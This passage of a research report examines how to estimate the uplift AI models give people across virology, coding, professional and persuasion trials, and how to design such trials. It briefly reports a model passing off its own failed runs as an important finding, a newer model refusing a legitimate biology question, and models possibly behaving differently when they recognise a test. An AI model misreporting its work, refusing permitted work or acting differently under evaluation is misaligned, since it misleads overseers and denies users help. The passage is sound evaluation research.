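Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both trials, which made it an anchor model, meaning an older model included in a new trial so that the two trials can be compared. Its ratio fell by a factor of 1.4. If a change in protocol lowered every model's ratio by that factor, Opus 4's 2.5 would correspond to 3.5 in the first trial. If the drop was only noise, this conversion would overstate Opus 4's ratio by 40%. Groups of eight to ten people are too small to show which explanation is right.

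According to *Claude 4*, Anthropic had set a threshold of 2.8 for this trial and judged Opus 4's result of 2.53 close enough that it could not rule out needing stricter safeguards. Under either reading of the ± figures, the interval includes both 2.8 and values far below it.

The trial gives reasonable evidence that Opus 4 helps more than Sonnet 4, but only a rough idea of how much either model helps. If the two models shared a control group, people with Opus 4 scored about 1.5 times as high as people with Sonnet 4, with an interval of 1.2 to 1.9 under the first reading and 1.0 to 2.1 under the second.

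#### Later models

The virology results do not improve steadily across the later models. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the number of critical failures in participants' protocols. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, people using the newer Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Nobody in the Mythos Preview trial produced a complete protocol.

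From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the uplift measured in the trial rose, and so did the score on the Virology Capabilities Test, from 48.3% to 57.4%. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, however, measured uplift fell. In trials this small that may well be chance, but a developer relying on the trial results alone would have expected the newer model to be less dangerous.

### Two models on one research task

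METR's two developer trials cannot be compared in this way because different kinds of developers took part in the second (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving all participants the same task and randomly assigning them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. METR published the result as an unpolished research note, and it covers only one task.

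A speed-up defined this way can be large even when the difference in results is small. Suppose people with Opus 4.6 have cut the script's running time by 50% after 4.4 hours and by 55% after eight, because the easy improvements come first. If people with Fable 5 reach 55% after 4.4 hours, they are 1.8 times as fast but only five percentage points ahead. An analyst needs the speed-up to predict how long a project will take, and the difference in results to predict the quality of research.

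The comparison of Opus 4.6 with Fable 5 also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. If a separate trial on the same task found that Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as working unaided, the analyst could multiply the two speedups and estimate that Fable 5 makes people 3.6 times as fast, provided that both trials measured speed at the same level of performance. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down, Fable 5 might only bring them back to their unaided speed.

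#### An accidental experiment with Fable 5

Evidence from ordinary work suggests a much smaller difference between models. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, and people who programmed with it in Claude Code mostly went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated the interruption as a natural experiment. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), losing Fable 5 barely changed the rate at which developers got their code changes accepted. Five model upgrades during 2026 didn't reliably raise that rate either, but starting to use a coding agent was associated with a much larger increase.

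Hua's study is observational and doesn't contradict METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the difference in ability was probably smaller. The studies also measured different outcomes. The number of changes a project accepts depends on how fast colleagues review them and which tasks developers choose, and a better model may have little effect on either. Work already under way could also have hidden a slowdown over such a short period. Still, a large gain on a fixed task may lead to a small gain in the total work people finish.

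### Thirteen models and professional work

Economists have tested far more models at once on ordinary professional tasks. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or without AI. For each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, so the relation between compute and uplift depends on the user's skill.

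In a second paper with the same main title, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to a control group. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and included analysing an experiment, evaluating contracts and making slides. Experienced professionals graded the work from 0 to 7. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 for a grade of 5 or more.

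#### Eight per cent a year

Each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by an estimated 8%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from 0.5% to 15%, so the trend is only just statistically significant.

The way Merali fitted the line weakens this evidence further. Merali plotted working time against the number of months from November 2022 to the model's release, and put the control group, about a third of the participants, at month zero. The slope therefore mixes the difference between newer and older models with the difference between using any AI and using none.

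Suppose 13 models, released at regular intervals between 6 and 30 months after November 2022, all cut working time by 15%. A line fitted to these results and the control group at month zero would still show working time falling by about 7% per year of progress, even though the later models are no better than the earlier ones.

The relation between compute and task time, which Merali fitted to AI users only, is a better guide to differences between models. Ten times as much compute was associated with a 6% reduction in time, but the interval runs from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase (p ≈ 0.31). In the point estimates, consultants were slower with larger models while analysts and managers were faster, though none of these differences is statistically significant. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and the rest to better algorithms. That split is very uncertain because the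 data are compatible with compute having no effect.

Compute by itself explains only 0.2% of the variation in working time among AI users, but this is a poor measure of how well the line fits the models, because most of the variation comes from differences between people and tasks. The published standard errors imply that individual times varied by about 20 minutes around an average of 25. With about 24 people per model, the average time for one model has a margin of error of about eight minutes, while a year of progress at 8% would save two minutes. A design with 13 small groups can therefore reveal a strong trend across all the models, but not whether a particular model lies on the line.

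The choice of outcome also changes the size of the effect. Merali reports that AI raised earnings per minute, excluding bonuses, by 81%. That figure is the estimated gain divided by the intercept of an adjusted regression. Without the adjustment, earnings rose from $0.98 to $1.47 per minute, or 50%. The average time per task fell by only 6%, which could be due to chance. A few very fast submissions can raise average earnings per minute by much more than they reduce average time. If a task pays $15, a person who finishes in five minutes earns $3 a minute, as much as six people combined who each take half an hour.

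#### Better models, same grades

The clearest result is about quality. For the analytical tasks, which needed no outside tools, Merali also had graders mark answers that models produced alone.

| Who did the work | Average grade | Change in grade with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 | |
| Models alone | From about 3.3 to over 6, depending on the model | +0.51 (0.21 to 0.82) |
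| People with a model | 4.3 | −0.03 (−0.33 to 0.27) |

Models with more compute produced much better work on their own, but people using them did little better than people using weaker models. People improved on what the weakest models could do alone and made the strongest models' work worse, so uplift in quality was about 0.8 points whether the model was small or large. A forecast based on benchmarks of the models working alone would have shown a steady rise in uplift.

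The grades also give reason to doubt the yearly trend. When Merali plotted grades on the same tasks against release date, again with the control group at month zero, they appeared to rise by almost 0.4 points a year. Among AI users alone, grades had no relation to compute. Release date and compute are different measures of progress, but the results most likely differ because the release-date trend includes people without AI.

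These participants used simple chat interfaces with limited tools. People who rely on agents, or who have learned when to accept a model's answer unchanged, might do better. The flat line describes how people used chatbots on short tasks and may not be a lasting limit.

Merali fitted the lines to models already tested in the trial, then extended the 8% trend to estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over the next decade. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, the interval around that trend gives a range of 10% to 34%.

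### Political persuasion

The largest set of trials that compares models measures how much a model influences the person it is talking to. These trials can't supply a figure for uplift, but they show how regularly a model's effect on people follows its scale when noise is small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK took part in three experiments with 19 models. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and in the treatment group the model tried to persuade them. The effect is the difference in final opinion between this group and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

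Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a line relating this effect to the logarithm of training compute.

| Models | Extra persuasion with ten times the compute, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own later training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

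The second row comes closest to isolating the effect of model size. Developers first train a model on a large body of text and then adjust its behaviour in a second stage, called post-training. When Hackenburg and colleagues held post-training constant, larger models were reliably more persuasive. They found no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness among commercial models, whose developers use different and mostly secret post-training methods.

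Four commercial models from the third experiment show why. The compute figures are estimates.

| Model | Compute, relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.1 |

The two versions of GPT-4o have the same scale, but in a direct comparison the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. That is a larger gain than the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling them to be persuasive, which was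 more than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

For these four models, the general line predicts less accurately than their average does. Predicting the average for each model gives errors with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Adding 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in compute, with the overall level set to fit the four models as well as possible, raises the standard deviation to 1.9 points. These errors are mostly real differences between models, because the trials were large enough to keep noise small. With a standard deviation of 1.9 points, a prediction for a new commercial model would be uncertain by at least 3.7 points either way.

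Hackenburg and colleagues use their line to predict gains of 1.59 points for a model with ten times the compute of current leading models and 3.19 points for one with a hundred times as much. Even the larger gain is smaller than that uncertainty. Like Merali, they fitted their line to models they had already tested, so the fit doesn't show how well the line would have predicted a model's result before it was tested.

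### How smoothly uplift has followed capability

Anthropic's virology ratios allow a rough version of the missing test. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 in February, May and November 2025. The first two ratios were 1.32 and 1.82. Extending that trend by release date on a logarithmic scale predicts about 3.5 for Opus 4.5, while assuming no change after Opus 4 predicts 1.82. The ratio in the trial was 1.97. One case with noisy ratios proves little, but the simpler prediction was more accurate than the trend, as it was for the four commercial models in the persuasion trial.

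Effects on people tend to grow with general capability when models span a wide range of it. The open models in the persuasion trials span a factor of about 5,000 in compute, and the fitted line rises by almost 7 points over that range, which is easy to see. The four commercial models span a factor of only 12. The line predicts a difference of 1.7 points between the smallest and the largest, about the same as the variation between models that scale doesn't explain, so scale doesn't reliably rank these four by their effect.

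The last model tested in a trial is seldom more than a generation or two older than the new model an analyst wants to assess. For a gap that small, the evidence favours starting from the older model's result on the same task and allowing for a change in either direction. The trend across models is more useful for predicting the average of many later models than for predicting the next one. In Merali's second trial, professionals produced work of the same quality with every generation of model, so for some outcomes there may be no trend to use.

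## Untested models that differ in kind

Most new models differ from older ones in degree, meaning that they score higher on the same benchmarks and people use them in much the same way. A model differs in kind if the relation between the cheap estimate and uplift has changed. In the earlier notation, uplift is f(z) plus a remainder, where z stands for the model's recorded features. Models that differ only in degree have different values of z but share the same f, whereas a model that differs in kind has a new f.

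Suppose novices who use a chatbot succeed at a task only if it gives them the right advice and they carry it out properly, which they do 40% of the time. Without AI, 10% succeed.

| Model | Benchmark score | Succeed with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested chatbot | 60% | 24% | 14 points |
| Newer chatbot | 80% | 32% | 22 points |
| Agent that carries out the task itself | 80% | 80% | 70 points |

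An analyst who has learned the relation from chatbots will be right about the newer chatbot but will also wrongly predict 22 points for the agent. The analyst can't detect this error from the agent's score. A change in kind can also happen without a new model, if the developer alters only the interface or the safeguards, or if users become more skilled.

### Scores near the maximum

OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A later model can't score much higher on any of these, however much more it helps people. In the earlier straight-line example, predicted uplift rises by 0.6 points for each point of score, so going from 98% to 100% adds 1.2 points, and any improvement in the model after that adds nothing. This breaks the range condition, because the benchmark can no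 longer show how far a new model is beyond the tested ones. If uplift keeps rising with ability, the prediction is at best a lower limit.

A harder benchmark solves only part of the problem. Someone has to run the older models from the trials on it before the trial results can be used with the new scores, and those models may all score close to zero.

Another option is an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on this index in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But a single number doesn't show differences in what models are good at. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a higher score than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but a lower one on software engineering (164 to 167). An analyst predicting uplift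 in programming would rank the two models differently depending on which score they used.

### Agents that do the work themselves

When people use a chatbot, much of the model's knowledge doesn't make it into their final result. A correction learned from chatbot trials subtracts that loss, but much of the loss may disappear with an agent, which would break the same-relation condition.

Merali's trial with professionals gives an idea of the possible size. The professionals averaged a grade of 3.5 alone and 4.3 with a chatbot, while the strongest models alone scored over 6. If the professionals had handed in the strongest models' work unchanged, the uplift would have been more than 2.5 points instead of 0.8.

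Agents can also make calibration easier. If an agent does the whole task, the success rate with AI is the agent's own success rate, which researchers can measure without participants. They still need participants to measure the unaided rate, but they can reuse that figure for every later agent as long as the task and the kind of people stay the same.

Few kinds of work have reached that point. The Remote Labor Index tests how often agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, at least as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's launch to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. The newer models also had better supporting software, which may explain part of the increase. A person would still have to finish or redo the remaining projects.

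Uplift can jump when people stop checking a model's work. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends 15 minutes checking the model's attempt and does the task from scratch if the attempt is wrong. On average, they save 25% of the time when the model is right half the time and 65% when it is right 90% of the time. Extrapolating from these two figures gives a saving of 70% for a model that is right 95% of the time. But if people consider 95% good enough to skip the check, they save almost the whole hour and accept one bad result in twenty.

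Something close to this has happened at Epoch AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so the organisation now partly automates that step.

On harder work, the user's knowledge still matters. For *LabBench* (separate from the older LAB-Bench), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge but had not applied it. An experienced biologist might supply such a hint without thinking, but a novice might not know one was needed. These agents could therefore help experts more than novices, even though the agents do most of the work.

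### Images, instruments and robots

In Active Site's laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, so the result mostly reflects advice given in words. If a later model can diagnose a problem from a photograph of a dish of cells, a line fitted to text benchmarks doesn't account for that ability. If the equation adds a score for image reading, the later model fails the range condition instead, because no trial tested a model that read images well with users who relied on that ability.

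The choice of image benchmark also matters. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. It argues that benchmarks built from the images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work, which includes failed experiments and conflicting observations. A novice asking for help is likely to have an ambiguous image of this kind.

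Robots can remove the need for manual laboratory skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed experiments, the laboratory ran them, and the results informed the next round. The cost of producing protein fell by 40%. That figure doesn't measure uplift, which would require a comparison with scientists who had the same robots but no model.

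The designers of a trial of such a system have to decide whether the control group gets the robots. If both groups have them, the trial measures what the model adds to an automated laboratory. If only the treatment group does, the trial measures the combined effect of the model and the laboratory, and most of that effect could come from the robots. Active Site's trial measured neither of these effects, because both groups did the work by hand.

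### Safeguards and open-weight models

Active Site's participants used models without safety filters. Public versions usually have filters, and a more capable model may have stricter ones, so uplift for ordinary users can fall as benchmark scores rise. An analyst who uses an unfiltered version's score to estimate uplift from the filtered version also violates the same-measurement condition.

bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) gives a small example. The author and a colleague asked several models how a chemical used in clinical sequencing breaks open human cells. Claude Opus 5 answered, and the colleague, an expert on the subject, graded its report at 75%. The newer Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Two models with openly downloadable weights, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85% at their highest effort settings. This is one question graded by the person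 who wrote it, so it says little about which model is best. It does show that a newer model can give less help with a legitimate question.

If refused users do as well as people without AI, and refusals are unrelated to how much people would have gained, then

uplift with safeguards = (1 − share of users refused) × uplift without safeguards.

If a model refused half of its users at random, an uplift of 20 points would fall to 10. Real refusals aren't random, because a persistent user may reword the question, and the same model can be inconsistent. bede.im reports that in one week Claude Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA and freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. The uplift without safeguards is still a useful upper limit, as long as the safeguards only reduce the help users get.

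Users can train an open-weight model further, or remove its refusals, after the developer has published its benchmark scores. The scores then describe a different model from the one in use, and the altered version may be untested. Fine-tuning on biology can also produce a combination of abilities that no trial has covered, such as expert knowledge of viruses in an otherwise mediocre model. Such a model falls outside the tested range even if its average score is ordinary.

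Without fine-tuning, open-weight models resemble somewhat older closed ones. On cybersecurity, the best of them score about the same as the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A trial of a closed model could therefore give some warning of what open models will do later. To allow for fine-tuning, researchers can train a stand-in model within stated limits on computing power, data and expertise. The estimate depends heavily on those limits, because someone with better data could produce a more helpful model.

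### Users who have learned more

People get better at using AI even when the models stay the same, which breaks the same-relation condition. In the opening example, if novices learned to carry out 60% of the correct advice instead of 40%, the newer chatbot's uplift would rise from 22 points to 38 with no change in its score.

Scientists are getting more practice with language models. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using them almost as often as specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. Training participants before a trial doesn't fully solve the problem, because the best way to use a model changes with each release. METR's published reflections on the Active Site trial leave open how to teach novices to get the most from new models.

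Finally, a model may perform differently when it recognises a test, so its score may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Taking one trial's conversations to later models

The fullest attempt to extend a trial's result to later models is *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. Using the records of Active Site's trial, they reconstructed what participants had done, read their conversations with the models, and compared the advice from mid-2025 models with that from 2026 models.

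Rodriguez and colleagues began with a step that participants could do entirely at a computer. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. The original analysis counted a choice of pieces as correct if the requested materials included the right ones. But many participants requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recounted the choices using laboratory notebooks, which recorded what each participant used in their last attempt.

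| Participants with AI | Original count | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also chose a method that could work | not counted | 29 |
| Assembled the DNA | 12 | 12 |

The original count had 12 of 56 people with the right pieces succeeding (21%), which suggested that most had failed at the laboratory bench, but the recount had 12 of 29 (41%). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a choice that couldn't have worked, however skilled they were at lab work.

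In the conversations, the models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the most consequential mistakes, and that mid-2025 models had been much less reliable when the user's question was badly written. Ordinary benchmarks rarely test how models handle such questions, because their own are usually clear and complete. Novices leave out details, so a model that copes with poor questions should help them more than its benchmark score suggests.

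#### From better advice to better results

For any evaluation, Batalis recommends asking what it measured and which claims that measurement supports. This evaluation measured the quality of advice, and it supports the claim that advice improved between mid-2025 and 2026. It can't show what the participants would have done with the better advice.

A participant's second message replied to the old model's first answer. A better first answer would have led to a different conversation, which nobody can reconstruct from the records. The records also contain only the questions people thought to ask. Even when a model answers correctly, the user may still choose wrongly. In the medical-advice trial by Bean and colleagues, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of users went on to name one.

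The recount allows a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose a 2026 model had led all 31 people who made unworkable choices to the right pieces and method. The number who would then have assembled the DNA depends on how well they would have done at the bench.

| Success of the 31 at the bench | Assemble the DNA, of 77 | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| None succeed | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
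| Half as often as the other 29 | 18 (24%) | 1.3 |
| As often as the other 29 | 25 (32%) | 1.8 |

The same improvement in advice could produce no uplift or nearly twice as many successes. The last row is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly despite poor advice may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can tell whether people with the wrong pieces would have failed later anyway.

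The effect on the trial's main outcome, completing all three core tasks, would be smaller in absolute terms. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the chance of finishing the sequence is the chances at each task multiplied together, so one hard task lowers the total. Only 14 of the 77 people with AI produced virus, and four of them had also assembled the DNA. If the other ten had assembled it at the 41% rate, about eight people would have finished, or 10%, compared with 6.6% of the control group. Even if all ten had assembled it, no more than 18% could have finished without improvement on the other tasks. Later models may well help with those tasks too, but this recount covers only DNA assembly.

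Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step partly because they expected a model to give correct advice if it had enough information, so an analyst can't assume that advice on growing cells improved as much, or that poor advice had been as large an obstacle there.

### Whether hands-on skill remains the limit

An opposing view is that novices lack tacit knowledge more than good advice. Laboratory work depends on this kind of knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that such skills come from hands-on teaching and include a feel for delicate procedures that a model can't pick up from text. For the same reason, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, treats a person's ability at the bench as the real issue, rather than a model's score on a computer-based test.

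This view still has considerable support after the recount. Of the 29 people who had the right pieces and a workable method, 17 failed. The 41% success rate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 26% to 59%.

However, more than half of the participants in each group learned to grow cells within eight weeks and without a teacher, so novices can pick up at least some hands-on skills. Bad advice can also cause failures that look like clumsiness. Someone who spent weeks on the wrong pieces before finding the right ones would have had less time to practise, but would appear in the recount as having failed at the bench.

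These readings imply different relations between benchmark scores and uplift. Uplift should rise as models improve if advice is the main limit, but if hands-on skill is, it should stay roughly flat until models can teach that skill, perhaps through images, or robots replace it. The existing trial fits both readings, but repeating it with a 2026 model could help separate them. The success rate for assembling DNA would stay near 16% if hands-on skill is the limit and approach 32% if advice is. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 110 people per group.

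The answer probably also depends on the user. Someone with a few years of laboratory experience already has much of the tacit knowledge and may be held back by one gap, which better advice could fill. The dispute is about novices, and evidence that they are limited by a lack of hands-on skill would not be reassuring about people who already have that skill. No usable trial has measured laboratory uplift in this experienced group.

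### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Models can also differ in ways that a benchmark index may not show. In November 2026, Epoch AI hand-graded six recent models on tasks from its own work. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for Epoch AI's own employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly level on Epoch AI's index, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

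The score is the share of requirements a model's work met, out of those that Epoch AI would apply to a human employee. An average of 65% can conceal serious faults. In the previous round, in October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong, Burnham and Bye note that someone would have had to reject or revise every piece of work in that round.

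October's results would have made the index look reliable. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored within two points of each other on the index, and both averaged 65% on the real tasks. An analyst who saw this and then learned that their successors were also level on the index would have predicted another tie on the real tasks.

Some of the 17 points could be due to the particular tasks. The October round had 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied by 25 points from task to task, the average difference across 11 tasks would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Epoch AI had also dropped the chart-making task because models had become good enough at it. Removing tasks that models pass lowers the average, so comparing scores from different rounds may understate progress.

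The models rank differently on other work tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields including chip design, finance and biology, but they rate it poorly at software engineering. A correction based on an overall index therefore needs an interval wide enough to cover differences between models with the same score.

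Epoch AI measured the models working alone, so the 17-point gap between them is not a difference in uplift. A person using GPT-6.2 Astra might catch many of its mistakes. In the general-knowledge study by Chang and colleagues, a 25-point gap between two models shrank to between 5 and 9 points once people used them. If the gap here shrank by the same proportion, it would be between 3 and 6 points. It could also grow if one model's mistakes were harder to notice.

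### Which corrections survive a change

The table sorts the changes by how much of an old correction an analyst can keep. The task and the comparison group are assumed to stay the same except in rows that mention them.

| Change | What to do with the old correction |
|---|---|
| Small update with similar strengths, the same interface and scores within the tested range | Keep it |
| Unmodified open-weight model that resembles a tested closed one | Keep it |
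| Stricter safeguards, if the question is what the model could do without them | Keep it |
| Scores slightly above the tested range, or a new benchmark after rerunning older models | Widen the interval |
| Same overall score but different strengths | Widen the interval |
| Somewhat more practised users, or better answers to poorly written questions | Widen the interval |
| Agent that takes over part of the user's work | Run a new trial |
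| Images or robots that replace a skill the old trial tested | Run a new trial |
| Fine-tuning on the subject of the task | Run a new trial |
| New safeguards, if the question is how much help ordinary users get | Run a new trial, or report only an upper limit |

Keeping a correction still means keeping its prediction interval, including the spread of the gaps between ordinary models. For the changes that call for a wider interval, the analyst can add a term for the possible shift. In the earlier invented example, four precise trials gave a corrected log odds ratio of 0.9, with an interval of −1.4 to 3.2. If the change might typically move the gap by another 0.5 in either direction, the interval becomes

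0.9 ± 3.18 × √(0.65² × 1.25 + 0.5²) = 0.9 ± 2.8.

The range of odds ratios widens from 0.25–25 to 0.15–40. The 0.5 is a judgement, and readers need to see it separately from the part that comes from trials. When the direction of the change is fairly clear, as with more practised users, extending the interval mainly in that direction makes more sense.

This approach stops being useful when the analyst can't put a sensible limit on the shift. In the opening example, the agent's uplift was 48 points higher than the chatbot relation predicted. An interval wide enough to cover that gap would include almost every result that mattered to a decision. A new trial need not always repeat the whole task. If an agent handles everything except the laboratory work, for instance, researchers could give every participant a correct plan and measure how many can carry it out. That would show how far hands-on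 skill limits the result, and researchers could reuse the finding for any later model that produces equally good plans.

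## Which models to put through a trial, and when to run another

When a developer has money for only a few trials, the best models to test depend on what the trials are for. Developers will usually want to test their newest or most worrying model, which is sensible if the only question is how dangerous that model is. A different set is often best if the trials are also meant to correct cheap estimates for other models.

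### Spreading trials across scores and developers

Take the straight-line relation between a benchmark score and the log odds ratio. As in the earlier example with four trials, each result has trial noise of 0.4 and each model's true uplift differs from the line by about 0.3, which together make 0.5. The variance of the fitted line at a score x is

0.5² × (1/4 + (x − average score)² ÷ sum of squared distances from the average score).

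The further apart the tested models' scores are, the larger the last divisor and the smaller the error. The table applies this to a new model that scores 75, treating the 0.5 as known.

| Scores of the four tested models | Margin of error, slope per 10 points | Predicted odds ratio could be off by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 64, 66, 68, 70 (the newest four) | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.44 | 3.2 |
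| 40, 40, 70, 70 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 40, 55, 70, 70 | 0.39 | 2.7 |

Trials of the four newest models reveal almost nothing about the slope, although those models are closest to the one of interest. Testing two models at each end of the range gives the best estimate of the slope but can't show whether the relation bends. The last design predicts just as well and includes a model in the middle, though one noisy trial there would reveal only a strong bend.

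Choosing cases to minimise prediction error is a standard problem in experimental design. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied it to language models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They found that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the variation in benchmark scores among public models, and they used a design criterion to pick small sets of models for fitting. They were predicting how models perform alone, so their results don't show that the same dimensions predict uplift, but they do suggest choosing models that differ in their strengths as well as their average scores.

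Models from one developer share much of their training, so their gaps are probably alike. If half of the variance in the gaps comes from differences between developers, four precise trials of one developer's models would understate the spread. A 95% prediction interval calculated from them would miss the gap for another developer's model about 14% of the time instead of 5%. This matters in practice because, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

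Testing only worrying models violates the selection condition and can cause large errors in the correction. Suppose a red team can tell exactly which models give more uplift than their benchmark scores predict, and the developer tests only those. If true uplift varies around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.65 on the log-odds scale, the tested models will be 0.52 above it on average. A correction based on them would overstate the odds ratio of a typical model by a factor of 1.7. The tested models would also differ less from one another than models in general, which would make the interval too narrow. The developer can still test a worrying model to make decisions about that model, but to estimate the correction it would do better to choose models at random within bands of benchmark score.

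### One large trial or several small ones

With K trials of different models, and a cheap estimate that has little noise of its own, the variance of the error in a corrected estimate is

γ² + (γ² + trial noise²) ÷ K.

If the cost of trials depended only on the number of participants, splitting the same participants among trials of more models would always reduce this error. The spread of the gaps would average out over more models, and the trial noise would average out to the same amount as before. But trials also have set-up costs, and METR's published reflections on the Active Site trial describe most of its costs as fixed.

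Suppose a trial costs $1 million to set up plus $5,000 per participant, and the budget is $6 million. If about half of people succeed at the task, trial noise² is roughly 16 divided by the number of participants. The table shows the typical error of a corrected estimate on the log-odds scale, where an error of 0.75 means the odds are off by a factor of about 2.1.

| Design | Participants per trial | Typical error if γ = 0.65 | Typical error if γ = 0.2 |
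|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trial of one model | 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 2 trials | 400 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 3 trials | 200 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| 4 trials | 100 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 5 trials | 40 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 1 trial of eight models | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Four small trials are better than one large one if the gaps vary a lot, but two or three are enough if the gaps are nearly constant. On a task as hard as Active Site's core sequence, where about 6% succeed, the noise variance is more than four times as large, and the best number of trials for γ = 0.65 falls from four to three. These figures assume that γ is known. One trial of one model gives no estimate of γ, which is another reason to test several models.

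The design in the last row does best because it has only one set-up cost and all eight models share a control group. About 92 people use each model and 260 use none. METR considers it straightforward to add another model once participants have been recruited, although each model still needs enough people. But a flaw in the protocol, or a control group that happens to do unusually well or badly, shifts all eight gaps in the same direction, and nothing in the trial would reveal it.

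*Principles and Guidelines* sets the threshold for statistical significance at 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. A trial needs about 70% more participants to meet this threshold with the same chance of detecting an effect. The stricter threshold makes sense for a trial whose result has to be judged on its own. But a calibration trial's estimate and standard error are useful even when the result isn't significant, so applying the stricter threshold to every calibration trial would mean testing fewer models for little benefit.

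### Linking trials with an anchor model

Because new models keep appearing, a programme has to repeat its trials, and the participants, graders and tools will change in the meantime. An anchor model, tested in both the old trial and the new one, allows for this:

linked uplift of new model = (new model − anchor, in the new trial) + uplift of anchor in the old trial.

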